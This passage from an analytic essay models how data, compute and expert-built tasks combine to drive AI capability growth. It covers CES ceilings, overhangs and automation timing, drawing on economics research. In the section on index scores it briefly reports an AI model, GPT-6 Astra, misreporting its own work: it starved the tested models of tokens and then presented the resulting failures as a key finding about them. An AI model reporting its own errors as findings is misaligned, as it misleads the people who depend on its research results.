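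The experiment probably also understates the value of better models. Patel and Han argue that model research has mainly made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into the available memory and bandwidth. FlashAttention, for example, is a faster way of computing one part of a transformer. It saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so a test of compute efficiency does not measure this benefit.

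The choice of test may favour data in another way. If the makers of a dataset select text because it improves benchmark results, the dataset will look better on similar benchmarks than on the full range of paid work. Epoch AI thinks such targeting should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast software progress in general, because models generalise to some extent.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or anything after pretraining. They say that if synthetic data turns out to be a poor way to extend a fixed stock of text, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements to datasets are things an automated researcher could find by trial and error. Better filtering is then an output of the research function and could speed up when AI takes over research,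 whereas new text and expert work are inputs a developer has to get from elsewhere. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain combines better filtering with broader collection, so we can't tell from it how much of the data term can keep growing through research alone.

### The rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most algorithmic progress to a few changes in method that increase efficiency more at larger scale. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and found that most had increased its efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the gains at small scale, including estimates from the literature for changes they couldn't test, combined to less than 100-fold.

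They then trained transformers and the older LSTM networks at several sizes. To reach a fairly poor loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, gives the following breakdown:

- Replacing LSTMs with transformers gives a factor of 352.
- Correcting the balance between parameters and data, as Hoffmann's scaling law recommends, gives 3.7.
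- All the changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale give 2.6.

Together these make about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithms. (This 88%, like the 3.7, only happens to match a number in Patel and Han's results.)

The weak point of the factor of 352 is that it relies on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and its training runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the trend is extended by more than five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope greatly changes the result. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs.

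The bigger limitation for the question of data is that they ran no experiments on datasets. Their reading of the literature suggested that better data was worth at most a factor of three, and they left it out of their total because the evidence was too uncertain. They mention data selection as one possible reason why that total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Patel and Han's estimate of a factor of 1.51 a year, compounded over the four years from 2019 to 2023, gives a factor of 5.2, which would account for most of that gap. The match is only suggestive, since the two studies measure efficiency at very different scales.

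The two studies conflict less than their headlines do. The switch to transformers dominates Gundlach's total, but Patel and Han's first recipe is GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Data's share of progress therefore depends heavily on the period and on the total we divide by:

| Period and total | Efficiency gain | Data's share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, Patel and Han's gains multiplied | 44 | 66% |
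| 2019–2025, Patel and Han's joint rate | 15 | 52–92% |
| 2012–2023, crediting data with all of Gundlach's gap | 22,000 | 19% |
| 2019–2025, at 3-fold a year | 729 | 38% |
| 2019–2025, at Epoch AI's 10-fold a year | 1,000,000 | 18% |

The last two rows assume that data contributed a factor of 12, as in the small experiment. Besides algorithms, the remainder could include synthetic data, RL environments and AI companies' private datasets, none of which Patel and Han tested, so the 18% is better treated as a rough minimum than as an estimate. "Mostly data" fairly describes what they measured, which is only a small part of what Epoch AI is trying to explain.

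Scale dependence may also distort recent estimates less than it distorts an eleven-year total, because compute grows only modestly between one model and the next. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company records a gain of about 3. Testing the new methods at the old scale of 10^25 would have shown a gain of 2.5. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish both numbers. The size of this distortion also affects r, the returns to software research.

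Epoch AI concludes that better data and scale-dependent methods both matter, but it isn't sure that together they account for the whole residual. It also notes that models improved a lot in the year before the review, although training compute grew little. This favours data, because scale-dependent methods need more compute to produce gains and so can't easily explain the improvement.

### What the companies' own figures add

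Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the work on the scaling law that Hoffmann's replaced, has since published some of the missing information. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and not just to more compute.

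This is strong evidence that the residual is large, because it comes from people who know the training compute that outsiders have to guess. It also strengthens Epoch AI's observation, since a company that improves its models without very large training runs can gain less from improvements that depend on scale. But "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute.

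Kaplan's statement compares algorithms with compute, so it doesn't show how much of the algorithmic part is data. The loss curve doesn't separate the two either, because, as 机器之心 notes, loss reflects a company's data engineering as well as its architecture and algorithms. Some of the measured progress may also come from compute used outside the final training run. backslashN reports that the limit of 10^26 includes RL training, but it may not include compute for experiments or for generating synthetic data. Kaplan gives such uses as reasons why compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. If a company uses a lot of compute to generate text and then trains a modest model on it, growth accounting based on the final run counts the resulting gain as software progress.

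The figures also show that a study of pretraining misses large gains. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. From GPT-4o to o1 to o3, the score rises from 127 to 142.5 to 149, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changes, from 0.904 to 0.902. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's measure, and their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Nearly all of these gains came after pretraining, where the data consists of tasks, graders and demonstrations. No public experiment has done for that stage what Patel and Han did for pretraining, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from better RL methods and how much from better environments.

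Pretraining progress sped up again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measures this loss on text from its own codebase, so adding more or better code to the training data could lower it without making the model much better at anything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

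The timing of the improvement is uncertain too. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. If so, growth accounting would show almost no pretraining progress in 2024 and 2025 and a burst in 2026, although researchers had worked steadily throughout. The same could happen with data, since a developer may collect and clean text for years before a training run is large enough to use it. Even an accurate breakdown of one year's progress can therefore credit one input with gains that depended on the others catching up.

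## What ceiling does a lagging input put on capability growth?

Suppose the supply of good RL tasks stopped growing while developers kept adding compute. If compute and tasks are complements, capability would rise for a while, then level off below a ceiling. Whether the ceiling matters depends on its height, which we can calculate from the CES function.

### Deriving the ceiling

Let x be compute and y the supply of tasks, with σ below 1:

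F = (a·x^ρ + (1−a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Since ρ = (σ−1)/σ is negative, x^ρ gets smaller as x gets larger. At σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and x^ρ is 1/x. If x grows without limit while y stays fixed, the first term vanishes and output approaches

y·(1−a)^(1/ρ)

which equals y·(1/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ)). More compute brings output closer to this value but never past it. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the first term keeps growing and there is no ceiling. The Cobb–Douglas case, σ = 1, has no ceiling either, because x^a·y^(1−a) rises without limit as x does.

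We can measure each input as a multiple of its present amount, so that x, y and F all start at 1. The weight 1−a is then y's share of today's spending, if developers divide their budgets sensibly. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so a ceiling of 20 means that unlimited compute with today's tasks would get developers as far as 20 times today's amount of both inputs. This compares one bundle of inputs with another, so it doesn't depend on how anyone scores capability.

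### How high the ceiling is

| σ | y's weight is 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 125 | 8,000 |
| 0.83 | 32 | about 3,100 | about 3 million |

The last row uses ρ = −0.2, the value that Zhang and Zhang assume for compute and data. The inputs are complements in every row, yet the ceilings range from barely above the starting point to more than six orders of magnitude above it. So a forecaster needs to know how far σ is below 1 and how much weight the scarce input has, not just that the inputs are complements.

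When σ is close to 1, small errors in it greatly change the ceiling. With a weight of 0.05, lowering σ from 0.83 to 0.8 cuts the ceiling from about 3 million to 160,000. The weight can be just as uncertain, since published estimates of experts' share of costs range from 5% to 75%, depending on which compute the analyst counts. At σ = 0.5, unlimited compute would have the same effect as a 20-fold increase in both inputs if the share is 5%, and a 1.3-fold increase if it is 75%.

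For pretraining with equal exponents of 0.353, ρ is −0.353 and each input has a weight of 0.5 on the optimal path, so the ceiling is 2^(1/0.353), or about 7.1. A balanced model with 7.1 times the parameters and 7.1 times the tokens takes about 51 times the compute, which matches the limit found earlier for a developer with a fixed stock of text.

### How long growth can continue before it slows

At the start, 1% more compute raises output by a%. This percentage falls as compute runs ahead of tasks, and it reaches 0.5% when

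x/y = (a/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ))

If tasks have a weight of 0.05, a/(1−a) is 19. At σ = 0.5, compute then has to grow 19-fold, which takes two years at the recent growth rate of training compute, 4.4-fold a year. At σ = 0.83, it has to grow about 2.5 million-fold, which takes ten years at the same rate.

The next table shows output when compute grows at that rate and the supply of tasks stays fixed.

| Years | σ = 0.5, weight 0.5 | σ = 0.5, weight 0.05 | σ = 0.83, weight 0.5 | σ = 0.83, weight 0.05 |
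|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 16 | 5.7 | 60 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 20 | 11 | 750 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 20 | 25 | 105,000 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 20 | 32 | about 3 million |

When the weight is 0.05, the two values of σ give almost the same output after one year, 3.8 and 4.0. No benchmark is precise enough to distinguish them, so a forecaster with a year of data couldn't tell whether growth was about to stop or could continue for another decade. After three years the difference would be obvious.

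### When the scarce input grows too

In practice the supply of tasks will probably grow, only more slowly than compute. Dividing F by y gives

F/y = (a·(x/y)^ρ + 1 − a)^(1/ρ)

If x grows faster than y, the ratio x/y rises without limit and F/y approaches the constant (1−a)^(1/ρ). The ceiling on F therefore rises in proportion to y, the scarce input, and F's long-run growth rate converges to y's.

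The weights affect how long this takes but not the final growth rate. Suppose compute grows 4.4-fold a year, tasks double every year, and tasks have a weight of 0.05. Output grows about 4.2-fold a year at first, eventually slowing to twofold. Growth is halfway between the two rates, on a logarithmic scale, after about four years at σ = 0.5 and 19 years at σ = 0.83. An input that takes up 5% of the budget today can therefore determine the long-run growth rate, though this may happen later than any date a forecaster cares about.

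### Weak links in economics

The best-known version of the lagging-input problem in economics is the cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967 in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. Industries that improve slowly, including many services, tend to take over a growing share of the economy from those that improve quickly, such as farming, so total growth depends more and more on the slow industries. If experts and compute are complements, experts' share of a training budget grows for the same reason.

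*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production processes in which a mistake in any of several tasks can reduce the value of the whole product. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the simplest case, we multiply the probabilities of getting each task right to get the probability that the whole process succeeds. If nine tasks always go right and the tenth goes right half the time, the process succeeds half the time, however much anyone spends on the other nine.

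When output is a product of probabilities, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 1, so the CES formula sets no ceiling. Output is still limited because no probability can exceed 1. A lagging input can therefore limit output even when σ is 1 or higher, if the other inputs have a maximum useful level.

Charles Jones applied the weakest-link idea to whole economies in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*. In a chain of complementary inputs, a problem at any point can reduce output substantially. But consumers can easily substitute one finished product for another, so the most productive firms matter disproportionately. Both effects can apply to AI. A customer who picks a different model for each job benefits from the best one available, but a developer training a single model without accounting tasks can't fill that gap with another developer's excellent accounting tasks.

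In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model the economy as a CES combination of tasks with σ below 1, in which machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. In one simulation, automation takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because their work is essential and scarce.

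Aghion and colleagues also consider a superintelligence that becomes infinitely productive at some tasks but not at others, so that output depends entirely on the remaining tasks. They note that computers became about 10^11 times faster after the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics left power plants little room to improve. Yet economic growth did not accelerate. If machines can do every task, this kind of ceiling disappears and growth can accelerate sharply. When the elasticity of substitution σ is 1, growth can explode even while people still do some tasks.

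### Infinite productivity at part of the work

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this argument. They ask how much total output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of costs today, the answer is

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The same ceiling formula applies here, with 1−s as the weight of everything that stays scarce. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. If all cognitive work, estimated at a third of GDP, became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by just under 20% at σ = 0.3, 50% at σ = 0.5 and 238% at σ = 0.75.

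Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 as their main value, because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1 and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. They also cite the share of income paid for computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though the amount of computing power in the American economy has grown enormously. If computers substituted easily for everything else, their share should have risen as they got cheaper. This is good evidence about the economy as a whole, but 0.3 describes how tasks combine into GDP, so it can't be used to infer how compute and data combine into a capable model.

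In their simulations, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines continue to improve as they have across American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Three versions of this simulation differ in whether people keep some tasks forever, but their paths look the same for 75 years. If every industry's machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

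Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that economic growth won't accelerate much until automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's work, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), stresses that slow economic growth would be compatible with rapid progress in AI itself.

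### When data itself has a limit

In the CES examples, output stops rising because there is too little data. Growth can also stop when data is plentiful. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, model firms that use data to predict the best way to make their products. The closer the prediction, the better the product. In the simplest version, expected quality is

Ā − 1/Ω − u

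More data raises Ω, the precision of what the firm knows, but quality can't rise above Ā − u, where Ā is the quality that a perfect prediction would give and u is the part of the error that no data can remove. The role of u is similar to that of the loss that scaling can't remove in the Chinchilla law.

Data could sustain growth in this model only if perfect foresight made infinite output possible and the future were fully predictable from data available today. Farboodi and Veldkamp consider both conditions unrealistic. Many firms can use the same data at once, but this doesn't remove the limit on growth because it only makes data more abundant.

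Knowledge also goes out of date, because the best way to make a product keeps changing. Each period, a firm loses a fraction 1 − 1/(p² + vΩ) of its knowledge, where p measures how persistent conditions are, v how much they shift at random, and Ω how precisely the firm knows the best method. With p = 1 and v = 0.1, the firm loses 9% of its knowledge per period when Ω is 1, and half when Ω is 10. The more precise its knowledge, the more new data it needs just to maintain that precision. RL tasks similarly lose value as models improve.

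Growth can continue if firms use the data for research, because each discovery builds on earlier ones and quality accumulates. For AI, a limit on how much data can improve a model directly need not limit how much it can contribute through research into better algorithms.

Economists have also modelled the technical and legal work of making data available to AI systems as a separate input. If the cost of this work can't fall below some minimum, better models and cheaper compute generally can't sustain growth by themselves. Suppose an AI service costs $1.00 in computing and $0.10 in data delivery. Free computing would cut the total cost by a factor of 11, from $1.10 to $0.10, and any further reduction would have to come from delivery. Barriers to moving data raise today's costs and also leave less data for later innovation.

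### Overhangs

If compute has run far ahead of tasks, most of it adds little to capability. When the shortage of tasks ends, developers' existing compute becomes more useful, and capability can jump. AI researchers call this unused stock an overhang.

Suppose tasks have a weight of 0.05 and their supply suddenly rises tenfold. The table shows how much output rises if compute and tasks were balanced beforehand, and how much it rises if compute had already grown 100-fold.

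| σ | Gain if compute and tasks were balanced | Gain if compute was 100 times ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 310% |
| 0.83 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 23% | 2% |

An overhang appears only when compute and tasks are complements (σ below 1). At σ = 1, the gain from new tasks is the same however much compute has accumulated. Above 1, the gain is smaller because the extra compute has already substituted for much of what the new tasks would have added. At σ = 0.83, the overhang is only mild, even with compute two orders of magnitude ahead.

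### Would better RL environments cause a jump?

The claim that good RL environments will cause a jump in capability assumes an overhang of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt argued against that claim in 2025, and the CES model helps show what his argument depends on.

One of Greenblatt's reasons is that environments had been improving all along. He thinks they drove a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025. If so, this input was already growing, and further improvements would continue the existing trend rather than break it. On this view, long-run trends in AI are the sum of many advances that each look exceptional to the people working on them.

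He also doubts that companies had overlooked something so valuable. Suppose σ is 0.5, the supply and price of tasks haven't changed, and compute has become 100 times cheaper, so developers have 100 times as much for the same money. An extra dollar spent on tasks then adds 100 times as much capability as an extra dollar spent on compute. A company would surely notice and move its money. Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI might spend around $30 billion in 2025, and a twentieth of that would buy 1.5 million environments at $1,000 each.

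This reply is convincing if companies can buy good environments, but suppliers told Barber and Denain that quality control, not money, limited them. An overhang can build up while a company waits for an input, even if it knows exactly what it lacks.

The shortage would also have to end suddenly. It might if AI became good enough to build environments for itself, but Greenblatt expects this to happen gradually, since AI that can't yet build excellent environments alone can still help people build mediocre ones. If the tenfold increase in tasks took three years, the 310% gain at σ = 0.5 would be spread over those years and hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

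Suddenly ending a severe shortage might produce a noticeable jump in capability, but not a transformative one. A gain of 310% is about a fourfold increase, and Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold increase in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress.

The speedup in progress in 2026 is poor evidence for an overhang in environments. METR guessed that AI's own work caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. That work may include building environments, but nobody has published a breakdown. OpenAI's burst of pretraining progress is a better candidate for an overhang, if gw is right that it came from a backlog of research. In that case, the unused stock would have been methods, and the missing input would have been a training run that worked.

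### Ways past a ceiling

A ceiling calculated from today's σ may be too low, because developers can change how they train. In the short run, they have a fixed recipe and can do little with extra compute except run that recipe for longer. Given more time, they can look for recipes that use more compute and fewer tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is σ when the set of automated tasks is fixed, and higher when firms can also change which tasks they give to machines. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American business since 1950 would not have happened if firms had used better machines only for the tasks already automated by then.

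A higher σ would raise the ceiling a lot. With a weight of 0.05, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts the ceiling from 20 to 8,000. Nobody has measured whether σ rises over time for compute and RL tasks. The possibility that it does justifies a wide range around a ceiling, but it doesn't justify ignoring the ceiling.

Developers can also work on the scarce input directly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti for assuming that new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, when people have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Coey adds that AI may change the parameters that economists estimate from decades of earlier data.

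Resources can also move towards a bottleneck. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects AI's effects on 65 American industries and finds that Baumol's cost disease reduces total growth only slightly if labour and capital can move freely between industries, or if consumers substitute readily enough between the industries' products. AI developers can move money from chips to experts, but chip engineers can't supply the expertise of a cardiologist.

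The most complete way to remove the ceiling is to use the plentiful input to make the scarce one. Suppose a developer can generate tasks with compute, but so inefficiently that doubling the present supply takes 100 times the present amount of compute. With σ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.05, generating tasks isn't worthwhile until compute has grown about 44-fold. After that, the developer should divide the extra compute between generating tasks and training on them. When compute has grown 1,000-fold, output is about 107 instead of just under 20, and it keeps rising in proportion to compute. Even a very inefficient method therefore removes the ceiling, as long as the generated tasks are as useful as human ones and the method doesn't get less efficient with scale.

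The ceiling returns if people still have to check every generated task. If checking takes a tenth of the time that writing does, the same experts can supply ten times as many tasks, and the ceiling in this example rises from 20 to 200. Developers can remove the ceiling only if they have graders they can trust without an expert's help.

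## How do several inputs change the date at which work is automated?

If a scarce input keeps growing, even slowly, capability eventually passes any fixed target. The shortage then delays automation, and the length of the delay depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose capability has to rise by four orders of magnitude, which in Davidson's 2023 takeoff model separates AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that can do all of them. Compute and software, treated as one bundle, grow tenfold a year. Environments and expert data grow threefold. The bundle has a weight of 0.7 and data has a weight of 0.3. If both inputs start at 1, then after t years

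F = (0.7·10^(ρt) + 0.3·3^(ρt))^(1/ρ)

The wait is the value of t at which F reaches 10,000, the capability developers would get from 10,000 times as much of both inputs.

- **Data ignored.** Capability grows tenfold a year, so the wait is 4.0 years.
- **Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1).** A threefold rise is 0.477 orders of magnitude, so capability grows by 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.477 = 0.843 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing 4 by 0.843 gives about 4.7 years.
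- **σ = 0.5.** Here ρ is −1, so we need 0.7/10^t + 0.3/3^t = 1/10,000. By that time the first term is negligible, which leaves 3^t ≈ 3,000 and a wait of about 7.3 years.
- **Leontief (σ = 0).** Capability equals the smaller input, which is data. So 3^t = 10,000, and the wait is about 8.4 years.

At σ = 0.5, compute and software have grown almost 20-million-fold by the end of the wait, so developers are waiting for data. The surplus of compute reduces the data they need from 10,000 times today's amount to 3,000 times, which saves only 1.1 years compared with the Leontief case.

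Most of the delay comes late. At σ = 0.5, the first tenfold rise in capability takes 1.3 years and the last takes 2.1, so a forecaster who checked the one-number rule after a year would find it only slightly off. If each tenfold rise adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, the one-number rule predicts full automation after four years. At that point, AI could do 87% of tasks under Cobb–Douglas, 68% at σ = 0.5 and 58% under Leontief.

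The growth rate of data is the assumption most worth varying. The next table gives the wait in years and adds σ = 0.83, the value Zhang and Zhang assumed for compute and data.

| Yearly growth in data | Cobb–Douglas | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 | Leontief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.1 | 6.5 | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| 5-fold | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

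The choice of σ moves the date by at most 1.3 years if data grows fivefold a year, but by more than eight years if data only doubles each year. A forecaster who doesn't know σ can therefore still give a fairly precise date if data nearly keeps pace.

willdepue puts AI companies' spending with data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year and expects more than $100 billion by 2030. A rise from $7 billion to $100 billion over four years is slightly less than a doubling every year, which corresponds to the top row if prices don't change. AI tools that make each expert more productive could move us to a lower row. The calculation may also count some data improvements twice, because tenfold is roughly the recent growth rate of effective compute, and some of that growth probably came from better data. A forecast would have to subtract that part from the bundle before giving data its own term.

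### When each task needs its own data

The calculation still assumes that a single level of capability unlocks all the work at once. Suppose instead that every task uses the same compute and software but needs its own data. Keep σ at 0.5 and the weights as before, and consider two invented tasks:

- Fixing software bugs needs a capability of 10,000, and its data grows fivefold a year.
- Handling insurance claims needs a capability of only 1,000, but its data doubles each year.

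With a single index, AI can handle claims after three years and fix bugs after four. When data is counted separately, it can fix bugs after 5.0 years and handle claims after 8.2. Because the order reverses, delaying every single-index date by the same amount wouldn't correct the mistake.

A job is a collection of tasks, so AI can take over the whole job only when it has learned the task that takes longest to learn. willdepue argues that this makes obscure data more valuable as models improve. A dataset that improves performance by 1% may not be worth collecting at first, but it may be once it takes an AI from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. willdepue also claims that current models would be as good at accounting, and at many medical and legal tasks, as they are at software engineering if their training data covered those fields equally well, but offers no test of this. Code is also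 much easier to check automatically than legal advice, which could explain part of the difference.

### Index scores and real work

If tasks depend on separate data, two models with the same overall score may differ greatly at particular kinds of work. Epoch AI has compared models on tasks that its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely automate the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

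Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied in that round, at 65%. They were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index was a good guide to how they compared. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two companies' newer models and four others in November. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

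Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. A forecaster can't tell from a record score whether AI is good enough to take over a given task.

A few tasks at one research organisation can't show how well an index predicts performance across the economy. In other tests, even the ranking of models depends on the type of work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

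None of these results shows that data is the cause. willdepue thinks it is, and attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to targeted collection of text, tasks and environments. But the companies also use different methods, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the data.

An average score is also a poor guide to when work will be automated. Hong and colleagues stress that work scoring 65% is still a failure, because a person has to find and fix every mistake. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. The requirements that AI already meets may also be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the time until automation has passed. A forecaster who looked only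 at the average would also miss individual tasks that are already being automated. For example, Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

### A model in which work produces data

Some tasks have much less data than others, and we'd like to know whether they catch up. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, study an economy in which each task needs its own data and doing the task produces it. In the basic version, the economy has a fixed workforce and a fixed amount of capital, which we can think of as computers running AI. The productivity of capital at task i is

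ψ_i = f_i·D_i^η

D_i is the stock of data on the task, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to data diminish. The factor f_i measures how useful the data is, and might be low for a long task with many steps and little feedback. The formula comes from the Chinchilla law, in which loss falls as a power of the amount of data once the model is large enough. To convert loss to productivity, Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity is the inverse of loss, perhaps raised to some power. This is a substantial assumption, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows how an accountant's output relates to a model's loss.

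People and capital can each do any task, and whichever is cheaper gets it. Write ψ_L for human productivity, r for the rental price of capital and w for the wage. Capital takes over task i when

ψ_i/ψ_L ≥ r/w

Automation in this model depends on prices as well as AI's ability. People may keep doing a task that AI can do because the computers are worth more on other tasks.

Each unit of output adds one unit of data to D_i, whether a person or a machine produced it, and data never goes out of date. People who keep doing a task therefore create the data that later lets AI replace them.

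### Which tasks stall

In this model, σ describes how easily the products of different tasks replace one another in total output. It is unrelated to how compute and data combine in training and has a very different effect.

Capital spreads itself over the automated tasks so that the output of each is proportional to ψ_i^σ. Because output is also new data, the stock of data grows in proportion to f_i^σ·D_i^(ησ). Dividing by D_i shows that its percentage growth is proportional to

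f_i^σ·D_i^(ησ−1)

If ησ is below 1, the exponent on D_i is negative, so tasks with less data gain it faster in percentage terms and the gap between tasks stops widening. The lead of the tasks with the most data keeps growing if ησ is above 1. The threshold is therefore σ = 1/η. Farboodi and colleagues use η = 0.2 in their simulations, so their threshold is σ = 5.

Below the line, AI eventually takes over every task. If tasks are complements and people kept one of them forever, they would go on producing data about it, so AI would become more and more productive at it. Capital would also become cheap relative to labour, because the automated tasks would produce so much that extra machines added little. At some point, using people for the remaining task would cost more than using AI. Complementary training inputs delay full automation, but complementary tasks favour it, because the economy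 can't do without the lagging tasks and keeps producing them.

Above the line, where products are very easy to substitute, automation can stop before it covers every task. Buyers switch to whatever AI makes cheaply, and capital moves into those tasks, which then generate more data. If tasks differ enough in how useful their data is, people keep doing some tasks permanently and may take others back from AI. Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity between tasks is 0.3, far below 5, so full automation looks like the relevant case if the rest of the model is right.

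### How fast the last tasks go

Full automation can still take a very long time. In the basic model with σ below 1/η, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

With η = 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so each halving of the human share multiplies the time elapsed by 16. With η = 0.5, each halving only doubles the time. Before this long tail begins, automation proceeds at a roughly steady pace, because the economy starts with a stock of data and new data adds little to it at first. In Farboodi and colleagues' plotted simulation, the slowdown becomes visible when AI already does about 95% of tasks.

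The long tail depends on the assumption that capital is fixed, which fits AI poorly, since training compute has been growing 4.4-fold a year. When Farboodi and colleagues let people save and invest in more capital, output grows without limit in finite time. Their model also isn't calibrated to calendar time, so the power law describes the shape of the path but doesn't give a date.

Tasks can also share data. Farboodi and colleagues replace D_i with a weighted sum of the data on all tasks, where the weights measure how much each helps with task i. If data from every task helps every other, directly or through a short chain of related tasks, AI eventually takes over all of them whatever σ is, but this can still take a long time. For example, if coding, mathematics and data analysis help one another a great deal but help nursing and plumbing only slightly, the first group attracts most of the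 capital. That improves AI at those tasks further, while the rest of the economy is automated later. The delay is longer when the links within the first group are strong and those leading out of it are weak.

Some tasks need a minimum amount of data before AI can do them at all. Farboodi and colleagues represent this by subtracting a constant C_i from productivity, which makes the minimum (C_i/f_i)^(1/η) units of data. At η = 0.2, doubling C_i multiplies the minimum by 32. They expect this data to come from paid experts and recordings of people at work.

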